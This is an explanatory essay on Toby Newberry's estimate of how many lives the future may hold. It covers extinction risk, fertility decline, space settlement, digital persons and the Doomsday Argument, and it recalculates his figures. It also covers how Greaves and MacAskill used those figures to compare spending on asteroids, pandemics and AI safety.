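# Toby Newberry on how many lives the future could hold

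## Who Newberry is and how he counts future lives on Earth

In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), Toby Newberry estimated how many human lives are still to come. His most cautious estimate, which assumes that humanity never settles anywhere but Earth, is at least 100 trillion lives in expectation, about a thousand times the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. When he allows for space settlement and for people who run on computers, the estimate rises to around 10^30.

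Newberry was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study big questions about civilisation's prospects. Its Research Scholars Programme began in 2018 and gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

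The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford body, published the report on future lives in May 2021. From 2018 until July 2025, philosophers, economists and psychologists there studied how to do the most good. The institute also published Newberry's second technical report of 2021, on the cost-effectiveness of detecting near-Earth objects. By December he was Parfit Scholar there, according to the *Research notes for “Global priorities research”* (2021), which credit him with writing a page on global priorities research for the charity Giving What We Can. He also advised the animated science channel Kurzgesagt on its video "The Last Human" and wrote a paper on moral uncertainty with the philosopher Toby Ord.

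### What an expected number is

An expected number is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone assigns a probability, or credence, of 99% to 100 billion more people living and 1% to 100 trillion. The likelier future contributes 99 billion to the average and the unlikely one contributes 1 trillion, so the expected number is about 1.1 trillion. That is about eleven times the number this person thinks by far the most probable, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely future.

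Numbers like this matter to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority or, in its strong form, that they matter most in the most important decisions today. Longtermist arguments often multiply a change in humanity's chance of survival by the number of lives at stake. This calculation requires the expected number of lives, not the most likely number or the largest possible one.

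Newberry found no serious earlier estimate of the expected number of future lives. United Nations projections of world population stopped at 2100. The closest thing to a precedent was a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which estimates that known physical limits allow at least 10^35 human lives, or at least 10^58 if some of them are digital. But Bostrom was estimating how many people could exist. Calculating an expected number also requires a probability that humanity will get that far. If that probability is one in a billion, for instance, 10^35 possible lives come to 10^26 expected ones. Bostrom's totals aren't a ceiling either, because he deliberately chose extremely low inputs. He assumed a billion lives per century for each star system, which is less than almost every estimate of what Earth alone can support.

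Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents", each of which is one human life or the existence of a successor being that matters morally as much. He needs this wider unit because, over long enough periods, evolution or technology may leave no one we would call human. He simply assumes that the unit stays meaningful over cosmological timescales.

### How long humanity lasts

Newberry estimates the number of future lives on Earth by multiplying the number of centuries humanity has left by the number of lives in each. To estimate the number of centuries, he first considers only natural dangers, such as supervolcanoes and large meteor impacts, and relies on a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall.

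The three authors argue from the age of our species. If nature had a high chance of wiping us out in any given year, it would be very surprising that we are still here. With a constant yearly risk r, the chance of surviving for T years is close to e^(−rT). *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost impossible to believe. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is about 10%, and they suggest that the true rate is probably lower. Under a constant risk, the expected time to extinction is the reciprocal of the rate, so humanity can expect at least another 87,000 years before nature ends it.

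One might object that only a species which has survived is around to ask the question, so that our survival is poor evidence of safety. Newberry's answer is that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered such effects and showed that they are unlikely to distort the estimate severely. The other limitation is that 200,000 years is a short record. It can rule out high rates of extinction, but it can't tell a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year from one of 1 in 10 million. To get beyond a lower bound, Newberry has to look at other species and at the geological record. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, his figures for each kind of evidence are these:

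| Evidence | Centuries remaining | Future lives on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of *Homo sapiens* so far | 10^3 | 10^13 |
| Lifespans of other hominins (about 970,000 years) | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Lifespans of mammal species (1 to 10 million years) | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Mass extinctions (one every 30 to 100 million years) | 10^6 | 10^16 |

He takes 1 million years from this range, a figure given in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). It seems a fair choice, though less conservative than "at least" suggests. The evidence from our own species alone gives 10 trillion lives, not 100 trillion. Mass extinctions suggest too long a lifespan, since most species disappear in the long periods between them. The hominin record is hard to interpret because, as Newberry points out, our ancestors played a central part in wiping out many of the other hominins. That leaves mammals, whose published extinction rates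 vary a good deal. A million years falls between the typical lifespans implied by two of the rates that Kurzgesagt quotes from Snyder-Beattie's paper. The highest of the quoted rates, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, implies about 560,000 years, and another, 0.4, implies 2.5 million.

### How many lives in each century

For the second factor, Newberry uses the United Nations' 2019 projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and assumes that the population stays at that level. He then treats this as 11 billion lives per century. In a steady population, the number of births each year equals the population divided by life expectancy, so the two figures match if life expectancy is 100 years. If it is shorter, more people are born each century, and his figure is slightly too low.

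A million years is 10,000 centuries, and 10,000 × 11 billion = 1.1 × 10^14, or 110 trillion lives.

Kurzgesagt calculated its estimate from births. It assumed humanity would last a million years in total, subtracted the 200,000 already past, and multiplied the remaining 800,000 by 125 million births a year to get 100 trillion. Its agreement with Newberry's figure isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations take their population figures from the same UN projections and their million years from the same kind of fossil evidence. Unlike Kurzgesagt, Newberry doesn't subtract the years already past. He is right not to if the yearly risk of extinction is constant, because a species' expected remaining time then doesn't depend on its age.

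### Why human-made risk hardly lowers the total

The estimate so far leaves out everything people might do to themselves. Newberry collects several forecasts of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% over 500 years. Bostrom put it at 25% or more over the long term, and Ord at about 17% over the next century and about 50% in all. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for extinction before 2100, while the forecast on the site Metaculus was 1%. These forecasts don't all measure the same thing. A catastrophe that ruined humanity's prospects but left billions of people alive would count in Ord's 50%, but might only slightly reduce the total number of lives.

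A 50% chance of disaster lowers the estimate less than one might expect. Human-made risk can at most cut the expected lifespan from a million years to zero, but human ingenuity could extend it by far more than a million years, since the biosphere may last for another billion. Newberry cites asteroid detection as a case in which people have already reduced a natural risk, and he thinks it feasible to reach what Ord calls existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low and stays low.

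Suppose that humanity has a 50% chance of dying out soon, a 49% chance of lasting the ordinary million years, and a 1% chance of lasting a billion. Early extinction adds nothing to the expected total. The million-year future adds 0.49 × 1.1 × 10^14, or about 5.4 × 10^13 lives. A billion years is 10 million centuries, which at 11 billion lives per century makes 1.1 × 10^17 lives, and 1% of that is 1.1 × 10^15. The expected total is about 1.15 × 10^15 lives, roughly ten times the 1.1 × 10^14 estimated when both human-made risk and human-made safety were ignored. If the risk of early extinction were still 50% but humanity had no chance of lasting a billion years, the total would be 5.5 × 10^13.

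A billion years is a thousand times a million, so a one-in-a-thousand credence in a billion-year future gives the same expected number of lives as a certain million-year future, 110 trillion. This holds even for someone who is certain that humanity will otherwise perish within decades. Newberry has this in mind when he writes that a shorter expected lifespan would take implausibly high confidence in near-term catastrophe relative to long-term security. The exact length of the long future matters little. Kurzgesagt, drawing on work about the ageing Sun, estimates that higher plants will die out after about 500 million years. If humanity's future ended then, the credence required would only double, to one in 500.

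The argument depends on the danger passing. If a substantial risk of extinction persisted century after century, the probability of a billion-year future would be far below one in a thousand. The argument also makes the total an expected value, which can come mostly from an unlikely future. In the example, more than nine-tenths of the expected lives come from a future with a probability of 1%, even though there is a 50% chance of a future with almost nobody in it.

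### Whether the population will hold steady

The assumption of a steady 11 billion people has held up less well than the assumption of a million years. Newberry granted that world population has rarely been constant, and defended the figure by pointing to Earth's carrying capacity, the number of lives per century that the planet can sustain. Published estimates go as low as 2 billion, but nearly all exceed 4 billion and some run to hundreds or thousands of billions. That shows there would be room for 11 billion people, but not that people will have enough children to fill it. According to Kurzgesagt, the projection Newberry was using had fertility falling to just under two births per woman by 2100, which already suggested that they wouldn't.

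Official forecasts have fallen only slightly since then. The United Nations (2024) expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and be 10.2 billion at the end of the century, and this was still its main projection in September 2026. Using 10.2 billion instead of 11 billion gives a product of 1.02 × 10^14.

What happens after the peak matters much more. More than two-thirds of humanity live in countries where fertility is below replacement, the level at which each generation replaces itself (about 2.1 births per woman where mortality is low), according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, judge that the world has probably fallen below replacement for the first time in history. Their model projects a peak of 9 billion people in 2056, as the Chinese news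 outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Longer projections vary widely. The demographer Samir KC extended four standard scenarios to 2300, and the results, given in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion, with 4.2 billion in the central case.

Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, asked what follows if fertility never recovers. They used the UN's figures up to 2100, then assumed that every country would gradually move towards a common birth rate and that life expectancy would rise to 100. If the common rate is 1.66 births per woman, the US rate in 2020, only about 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so four-fifths of all human lives would have already begun.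 At East Asia's rate of 1.2, the population would fall below 1 billion by 2340 and halve again in the next forty years.

Thirty billion is less than a three-thousandth of Newberry's total, and the count could fall that low without a catastrophe. If each generation has about four-fifths as many births as the one before, the sum of all generations converges to roughly five times the first. Whether the last few people die out in the year 3000 or survive for a million years therefore makes almost no difference to the count. Newberry concluded that an expected total under 100 trillion would require both extraordinary scepticism about the grander futures and extraordinary confidence that humanity will soon destroy itself. Low fertility makes the second condition unnecessary, and it may also shorten humanity's future. Geruso and Spears (2023), in a chapter addressed to longtermists, warn that a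 small population could succumb to a threat that a larger one would survive. On this view, how long humanity lasts depends partly on its population, whereas multiplying a duration by a population treats the two as independent.

The best reply is that fertility may rebound, since a million years is a long time. In Spears and colleagues' models, the population settles at about 8 billion if the return to replacement fertility begins in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it begins in 2175. If each life lasts 100 years, those populations give 8 × 10^13 and 2 to 4 × 10^13 lives over a million years. The late rebound reduces Newberry's estimate by a factor of three to five, which is small next to the other uncertainties. Spears and colleagues present all their scenarios as conditional, and say their method was never meant for a world of very few people.

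The demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, whom Spears and colleagues cite, give a 90% chance that global fertility will be below replacement in 2250, and the same for 2300. Their estimates don't cover the other 999,700 years or so. Some people expect fertility to rebound because groups with large families will pass on their habits and eventually outnumber everyone else. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues dispute this in a 2022 article, "Intergenerational Transmission is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth".

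We can calculate the expected number of future lives without settling whether population decline will be permanent. Someone with a 10% credence in a late rebound to 3 billion people, and 90% in permanent decline, should still expect about 3 trillion lives over a million years, a hundred times the 30 billion of the low-fertility scenario. This person could get back to 100 trillion by adding a 1% credence that technology will one day let Earth hold a steady trillion people, which is within the published range of carrying capacities. One percent of a trillion lives per century, over 10,000 centuries, is 10^14. But 11 billion is then no longer a conservative floor, and nearly all of the expected lives depend on a possibility to which this person gives a 1% chance.

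## Space settlement, digital persons and the figure of 10^30

The figure of 10^30 comes from futures in which humanity leaves Earth. Newberry considers three, in which people settle the Solar System, the Milky Way, or other galaxies as well. For each he again multiplies a duration by a carrying capacity. He argues only that it would be overconfident to give these futures a negligible probability, not that any of them is likely. The totals are so large that a small probability is enough for his argument.

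### Three sizes of settlement

Most of the evidence for a million-year lifespan stops applying once people also live beyond Earth, because no other mammal has left the planet, and supervolcanoes and asteroids strike one planet at a time. Newberry therefore reasons that if humanity settles the Solar System, it should last at least the million years it could expect on Earth, and at most the 5 billion or so years the Sun has left in its main phase. If every duration between those bounds is equally likely, the average is about 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries.

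Newberry assumes that energy limits the population. The Sun emits about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth, so if Earth's share supports 11 billion people, the Sun's full output could support about 2 × 10^19. Most of them would live in artificial habitats in open space, where construction takes less energy than on a planet. Over 2.5 × 10^7 centuries, 2 × 10^19 lives per century comes to 5 × 10^26, or 10^27 to the nearest power of ten. Even someone who gives full settlement a one-in-a-million chance should then expect 10^21 lives.

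A few natural disasters could affect the whole Solar System. One is vacuum collapse, in which empty space proves unstable and collapses. Newberry cites an upper limit of 1 in 10 million per century for this risk and treats its effect as negligible. That is fair if the true risk is near the best guesses, which are tiny, but a risk at the upper limit would cut the average duration from 2.5 billion years to about 800 million.

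For the Milky Way, the lower bound on duration is 2.5 billion years, the same as for the Solar System. The upper bound is 10 trillion years, when the galaxy will have almost stopped forming stars. Newberry halves the average of 5 trillion years to 2.5 trillion because vacuum collapse could matter over so long a period. The galaxy's capacity is the Solar System's capacity multiplied by the number of stars, which is between 100 billion and 400 billion.

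The largest scenario covers the affectable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could eventually reach. The expansion of space carries galaxies beyond it away too fast for even light to catch them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it. Newberry leaves the duration unchanged because stars will stop forming everywhere at about the same time. He assumes that humanity might reach anywhere from the roughly 80 galaxies in our Local Group to all 20 billion, with an average of about 4 billion.

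### Digital persons

These totals count biological people. Newberry then asks how many digital persons the same sunlight could support. These would be beings that run on computers and have the moral standing of persons. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a computer could sustain a digital person on similar power, and 1% of Earth's sunlight went to such computers, he calculates that the planet could support 1.4 × 10^14 digital persons, nearly 13,000 times the 11 billion people in his biological estimate.

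Newberry's main text gives Earth's sunlight as 1,730 terawatts, which would support fewer than a trillion digital persons. He calculates his answer in a footnote, using 170,000 terawatts and 12 watts per person. The larger power figure is correct, since Ord puts the sunlight Earth intercepts at about 200,000 terawatts. At 20 watts per person the result would be 85 trillion, which is close enough to Newberry's answer.

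Current hardware would need roughly ten times the target of 20 watts. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, adopts an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia's B100 chip can do 3.5 times as many, at 16-bit precision, on 700 watts, which works out to about 200 watts per brain before cooling. Energy efficiency is improving by about 40% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap closes in about seven years. But the comparison is rough, because brains don't do this kind of arithmetic, and it doesn't show whether a computer doing that much arithmetic would be a person.

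For the Solar System, Newberry estimates that 1% of the Sun's output could support about 10^23 digital lives per century. He multiplies this by the number of stars in the galaxy and then by the number of galaxies. The table shows his published figures, and the last column gives each total as recalculated from the inputs in his text.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Published total | Recalculated total |
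|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 10^41 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 10^44 |
| Affectable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 | 10^50 |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 | 10^54 |

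### Checking the arithmetic

The largest discrepancy is in the biological capacity of the Milky Way, which Newberry puts at 10^25 lives per century. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 by 10^11 stars gives 2 × 10^30. The multiplier is sound, since Ord estimates that the galaxy gives out about 100 billion times the Sun's power. The same mistake shows in the ratio of digital to biological lives, which is about 10^4 on Earth and in the Solar System but 10^9 in the Milky Way, even though spreading computers across a galaxy doesn't make them more efficient. The mistake carries over to the affectable universe, so both biological totals are too low.

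Newberry also makes some smaller slips. He says he uses the same duration for the affectable universe as for the Milky Way, but he writes 50 trillion years for the first and 2.5 trillion for the second. As a result, his text gives 10^46 lives for a scenario that has 10^45 in his table. He also puts the midpoint between 80 galaxies and 20 billion at 4 billion in one place and 8 billion in another, when it is 10 billion. He called the report a working draft that "likely contains errors", and none of these slips affects his argument that the future is vast.

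To show how robust his result is, Newberry imagines an extremely conservative reader, who gives settlement of the Solar System a probability of 1 in 10,000 and rules out settlement beyond it. This reader expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital persons, who would use resources a billion times as efficiently as biological people. Newberry concludes that the reader should still expect 10^28 lives.

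By the method the report describes, the biological part is 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23 lives. The digital part is 10^-4 × 10^27 × 10^-12 × 10^9 = 10^20, which is too small to matter. The total is about 10^23, a hundred thousand times less than the published figure of 10^28. A misprinted exponent can't explain the difference, because Newberry also writes the number out as "10 billion billion billion". On these inputs, the expected number of lives would be only about 10^27 even if humanity were certain to settle the Solar System.

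The corrected figure still supports Newberry's point, since it is a billion times the 10^14 lives he expects on Earth. By his own numbers, the Solar System adds more to the expected total than Earth does for anyone who puts the chance of settling it above one in 10 trillion.

The headline figure of 10^30 is harder to interpret, because the report doesn't state the credences behind it. It links to a Monte Carlo model, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times and averages the results, and readers can enter their own credences. In the table, 10^30 is the total for a Solar System full of digital persons. An average over all the scenarios could be that low only for someone who nearly rules out the larger ones. The digital Milky Way has 10^45 lives, so any credence above 10^-15 in that future pushes the average past 10^30. Even the published figure for a biological Milky Way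 pushes it past 10^30 at any credence above one in a million.

Newberry writes that it seems overconfident to believe humanity will never expand beyond the Solar System. If he gave a digital Milky Way a one-in-a-million chance, his expected total would be 10^39 lives. The figure of 10^30 therefore makes sense for readers who consider only the Solar System, but his reasoning implies a higher one once the larger scenarios have the credences he recommends. Those credences have the least evidence behind them of all his inputs, and lowering one from a millionth to a billionth lowers the answer a thousandfold.

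### Whether settlers would fill the space

All these totals assume that people settle each region up to its carrying capacity. Humanity is nowhere near doing that on Earth. It controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the power that reaches Earth as sunlight, according to Ord. Falling birth rates also give reason to doubt that people multiply whenever there is room. If settlers of the Solar System also fell short by a factor of 10,000, the total would drop from 10^27 to 10^23. Bostrom's total of 10^35 rests on more modest assumptions about settlement. In the passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, he assumes that only a tenth of the stars have a planet that people could live on, and that they live there for a billion years.

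The estimate could be too high or too low for physical reasons. A civilisation travelling at only a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth of the matter that Ord counts as affectable, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, but dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7%. If anyone learned to do that, it would support far more lives than starlight alone. Travel time is less of a constraint, because a civilisation moving at a steady speed would arrive at 99% of the galaxies it could ever reach within 100 billion years, which is 4% of the 2.5 trillion years in Newberry's estimate.

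The uniform distributions have a fairly small effect on Newberry's expected values, because an expected value depends mostly on the upper bound. Treating every duration between a million and 5 billion years as equally likely leaves only a 1% chance that civilization lasts less than 50 million years after settling the Solar System, which is very optimistic. If each factor of ten were equally likely instead, the median would fall from 2.5 billion years to about 70 million, but the average would fall only to about 590 million, a quarter of Newberry's figure.

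The upper bound matters only if a civilisation has a real chance of surviving that long. Ord thinks independent settlements would make a civilisation far more robust, but he warns that its values might drift so far that we'd be tempted to say something else had replaced it. Newberry sets this problem aside with his assumption about the unit he counts.

Newberry also treats the creation of digital persons as independent of how far humanity spreads, an assumption he notes is conservative. The two are probably linked, because crossing between groups of galaxies would take millions of years and Ord expects such journeys to be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Suppose someone gives intergalactic settlement and digital persons a 1% chance each. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If only digital persons can make the journey, the chance of both is 1 in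 100, and the expected number of digital lives beyond our group of galaxies is a hundred times higher.

### From capable machines to persons

Newberry's evidence that digital persons are feasible comes from surveys about AI that matches human abilities. In 2016, more than 300 machine-learning experts gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Shiller cites some later forecasts in which artificial general intelligence might arrive within a few years. But how soon capable machines arrive doesn't settle whether they will be persons. Newberry accepts that a system could have general intelligence without mattering morally, and concludes only that digital persons are somewhat less likely than artificial general intelligence.

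Shiller tries to estimate how many digital minds people will build by 2050. He counts a system as a digital mind if it shows several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He doesn't try to decide which machines are conscious. His first method considers possible uses, including virtual friends, robot pets, office workers and the inhabitants of simulated worlds. For each use, he estimates when a viable product will appear, how many customers will adopt it and what fraction of the products will qualify as minds. A Monte Carlo model turns these guesses into a range for every year.

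The medians for each use add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.34 billion in 2050, while the means add up to 265 million and 12.1 billion. The sum of the medians is only a rough guide to the median of the total. Virtual friends, assistants and characters for role-play dominate the median figure, while artificial researchers, office workers and simulated people contribute much more to the mean. Companies may well do that work with systems that barely resemble minds, in which case the number of these digital minds will stay small. If companies use digital minds instead, human demand for company won't limit how many they run. The expected number therefore depends heavily on kinds of mind that may never be common, much as Newberry's total depends on distant galaxies.

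The second method starts from computing power. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 3 × 10^25 operations per second by 2050. If between 0.01% and 0.1% of that capacity goes to digital minds, it could run from 3 million to 20 billion of them at once. The low figure assumes that each mind needs as much computation as a human brain, and the high figure assumes that each needs only as much as a small language model. He concludes that demand is more likely than computing power to limit the numbers, since being able to produce vast numbers of minds doesn't mean that anyone will choose to.

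Shiller's model counts against the assumption that digital persons will fill Earth to capacity, at least in the next few decades. Its mean for 2050 is about a ten-thousandth of the 1.4 × 10^14 that Newberry thinks Earth could support, and many of the minds it counts are far from a whole human life. Shiller expects a virtual friend, for example, to run for about six hours a week. Still, 2050 is very early in a future of millions of years. The model also leaves out autonomous systems that reproduce, whose numbers human demand would not limit. Shiller thinks these numbers could become very large if regulation didn't prevent it.

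### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry attributes to Brandon Carter, would undercut all these estimates even if their physics is correct. Only a tenth of all the people who will ever live are among the first tenth to be born. If we have no reason to think our place in the birth order is special, there is a 90% chance that we aren't among that first tenth. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so there is a 90% chance that the total will be less than a trillion.

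The probability that the total number of births exceeds k times the births so far is 1/k. For k = 2, the probability is one half, so the median total is 200 billion, with as many births in the future as in the past. The probability that the total exceeds 10^14 is 1 in 1,000, and the probability that it exceeds 10^30 is 10^-19.

Newberry replies that the argument is highly contentious, and gives the Self-Indication Assumption as an example of a rebuttal. On this assumption, we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all possible observers, which makes worlds with more people more probable to begin with. Suppose that totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people seem equally likely at first. Our early birth rank is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion. But the world with 200 trillion people has 1,000 times as many observers we might have been, so the assumption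 makes that world 1,000 times more probable before we consider our birth rank. The two effects cancel, so our birth rank gives us no evidence about the total.

The Self-Indication Assumption does affect the largest scenario, though. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* uses it to study why we see no aliens, and estimates that other civilisations may already hold about 95% of the reachable universe by the time ours arrives. That would cut the figure of 10^54 twentyfold, which makes little difference to a number that large. But the paper also estimates that the others would eventually take about 70% of the remaining 5% if we never came, so only about 1.5% of the reachable universe would stay empty without us.

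Newberry also points out that the Doomsday Argument implies an infinite expected number of people. The probability that the total is between 10 and 100 times the births so far is 9%. For 100 to 1,000 times it is 0.9%, and so on. Each range is a tenth as likely as the one before but has totals ten times as large, so every range adds the same amount to the expected number. That amount is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) times the births so far, or 230 billion people. There are infinitely many ranges, so the expected number is infinite, even though the median is only 200 billion.

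This reply works only if the number of future lives has no upper limit. Newberry does include the condition "given infinite time", but the affectable universe is finite. If the total can't exceed 10^54, the largest figure in his table, there are only 43 such ranges. The average is then about 100 times the births so far, or 10 trillion people, which is a tenth of his estimate for Earth alone. Raising the limit to 10^100 would only double the average.

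His other reply is more convincing. The Doomsday Argument supplies at most a starting probability for someone with no other evidence, and we have plenty. A related debate about predicting how long things last supports him. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that gives any phenomenon a 50% chance of ending before it reaches twice its present age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* shows that the rule follows only from one particular choice of starting probabilities. A sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), restricts the rule to phenomena with no identifiable timescales. Humanity has several, including the typical lifespan of a mammal species. Our past is also evidence about the risks we face. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that a longer past can suggest a longer future even when the yearly risk of ending is constant, provided that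 we don't know how large that risk is.

Evidence of this kind supports a million years on Earth much better than it supports a populated galaxy. The Doomsday Argument lowers the probability of each future in proportion to its size, so anyone who accepts it can't rely on a small credence in an enormous future. A total above 10^45 lives starts with a probability of 10^-34, and showing that interstellar travel is possible doesn't raise that nearly enough to compensate. But someone who is unsure about the argument can average over that uncertainty too. With a 90% credence in the Doomsday Argument and 10% in Newberry's reasoning, the expected total falls only from 10^30 to 10^29.

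## What the numbers imply for asteroids, pandemics and AI

Newberry applied his estimate to a real programme in a second report of May 2021. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, calculated what the search for dangerous asteroids had cost per life saved. Since the mid-1990s, astronomers have tracked over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, and very probably all those of 10 km or more. A search that finds nothing on a collision course saves nobody, so he values it as it looked beforehand, when it might still have found something. His formula is:

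cost per life = cost / (P × D × A)

P is the probability of an impact in the next century, leaving aside what the search discovered. D is the expected number of lives lost if an impact happens, and A is the chance that early warning would prevent that loss. Newberry puts the cost of the search at $600 million and A at 5%. The 5% is only a placeholder, since nobody has ever averted an impact.

For asteroids between 1 and 10 km across, P is 1 in 5,000 and D is 1.9 billion deaths, a quarter of the population. The search therefore saved an expected 19,000 lives, at $31,600 each. For asteroids of 10 km or more, P is only 1 in 1.5 million, but Newberry assumes an impact would have at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction. One percent of the 10^14 lives in an Earthbound future is 10^12, so the search saved an expected 33,000 lives, at $18,000 each. If humanity's future extends to the Solar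 System and contains 10^27 lives, each dollar saved about 500 million lives in expectation.

Newberry presents the first two results as alternatives, but the same search protects against both sizes of asteroid, so the results can be added to give about 52,000 lives at $11,500 each. That is far below the $9 million at which governments commonly value a life, but three times the $3,500 or so that Newberry quotes for the most effective traditional charities. So if humanity stays on Earth, a donor could have done better by giving to those charities, even counting 10^14 future lives.

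His estimate for future detection contains a mistake. He assumes tracking the remaining asteroids would cost $1.2 billion and arrives at just under $1,800 per life by multiplying a risk of 1 in 150 million by all 10^14 lives. He leaves out the 1% chance that an impact causes extinction and the 5% chance of averting it. Including both makes the cost 2,000 times higher, or $3.6 million per life.

### Lives per $100

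In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use Newberry's numbers to argue more broadly about how a society should spend its money. They assume for the calculation that value is total welfare, so an additional life in the far future counts as much as a life saved today. They compare each way of spending money with insecticide-treated bednets, which save about one life from malaria per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

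Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism" reprints six of Newberry's scenarios, including the understated total for a Milky Way settled by biological humans, but its own estimates don't depend on that total. Its main estimate of 10^24 expected lives requires only a one-in-a-thousand credence in a settled Solar System, and its low estimate of 10^18 requires one in a billion. A restricted estimate of 10^14 is for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital persons. The paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The chapter seems to keep the scenarios, since Schmidt and Barrett's "Longtermist Political Philosophy" (2023) cites it for 10^14 lives and for a range of 10^18 to 10^45.

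A large future matters to a decision only if someone can predictably affect it, and the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world tend to last once reached. Extinction is permanent, and a species that avoids it may survive for a very long time. An action that makes the better of two lasting states more likely can therefore have an expected effect that doesn't fade.

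The table gives their results in lives per $100. For AI, the unit is a benefit as valuable as saving that many lives.

| Spending | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Past asteroid detection | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Future asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
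| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, AI is the only option that beats bednets by a large margin. Pandemic prevention falls slightly short of bednets, and future asteroid detection falls far short. Past asteroid detection does twice as well as bednets, but only because Greaves and MacAskill use a cost of $71 million, the total up to 2012. At Newberry's $600 million, it saves about 0.006 lives per $100, a quarter of what bednets achieve. The lower cost is defensible because by 2012 the survey had found all the asteroids at least 10 km wide in over 99% of the sky.

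### Why the size of the future doesn't put AI first

Within each column, every long-term figure is a reduction in the risk of catastrophe multiplied by the same number of lives. The figure for AI is therefore about 5,500 times the figure for pandemic prevention whether the number of lives is 10^14 or 10^24. Newberry's estimate strengthens the case for choosing either one over bednets, but it doesn't affect which of the two should come first.

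The ranking comes from the other inputs. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill average two of three published estimates to get an extinction risk of 1 in 22,000 over the next century, and assume that $250 billion would reduce it by 1%. For AI, they assume a risk of 1 in 1,000 and suppose that $1 billion would reduce it by 1%. The 5,500 is 22 times 250, because the assumed AI risk is 22 times higher and the assumed cost of reducing it by 1% is 250 times lower.

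Most of the gap comes from the difference in cost, but the two costs aren't directly comparable. The $250 billion would strengthen healthcare systems in general. Greaves and MacAskill note that it isn't aimed specifically at extinction and is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost. The $1 billion for AI is "carefully targeted". If targeted spending on pandemics could also achieve a 1% reduction for $1 billion, it would yield about 4.5 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate. The extinction risk from pandemics is also very uncertain, with published estimates ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. The highest comes from a model that Greaves and MacAskill set aside as flawed. At 1 in 50, the same targeted spending would yield 2,000 lives per $100, twenty times the figure for AI.

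Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They cite surveys to support their 0.1% risk figure, which is well below the survey estimates. In one survey, 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for an existential catastrophe from human-level AI. They have no comparable evidence for the 1% reduction per $1 billion, which is their own judgment.

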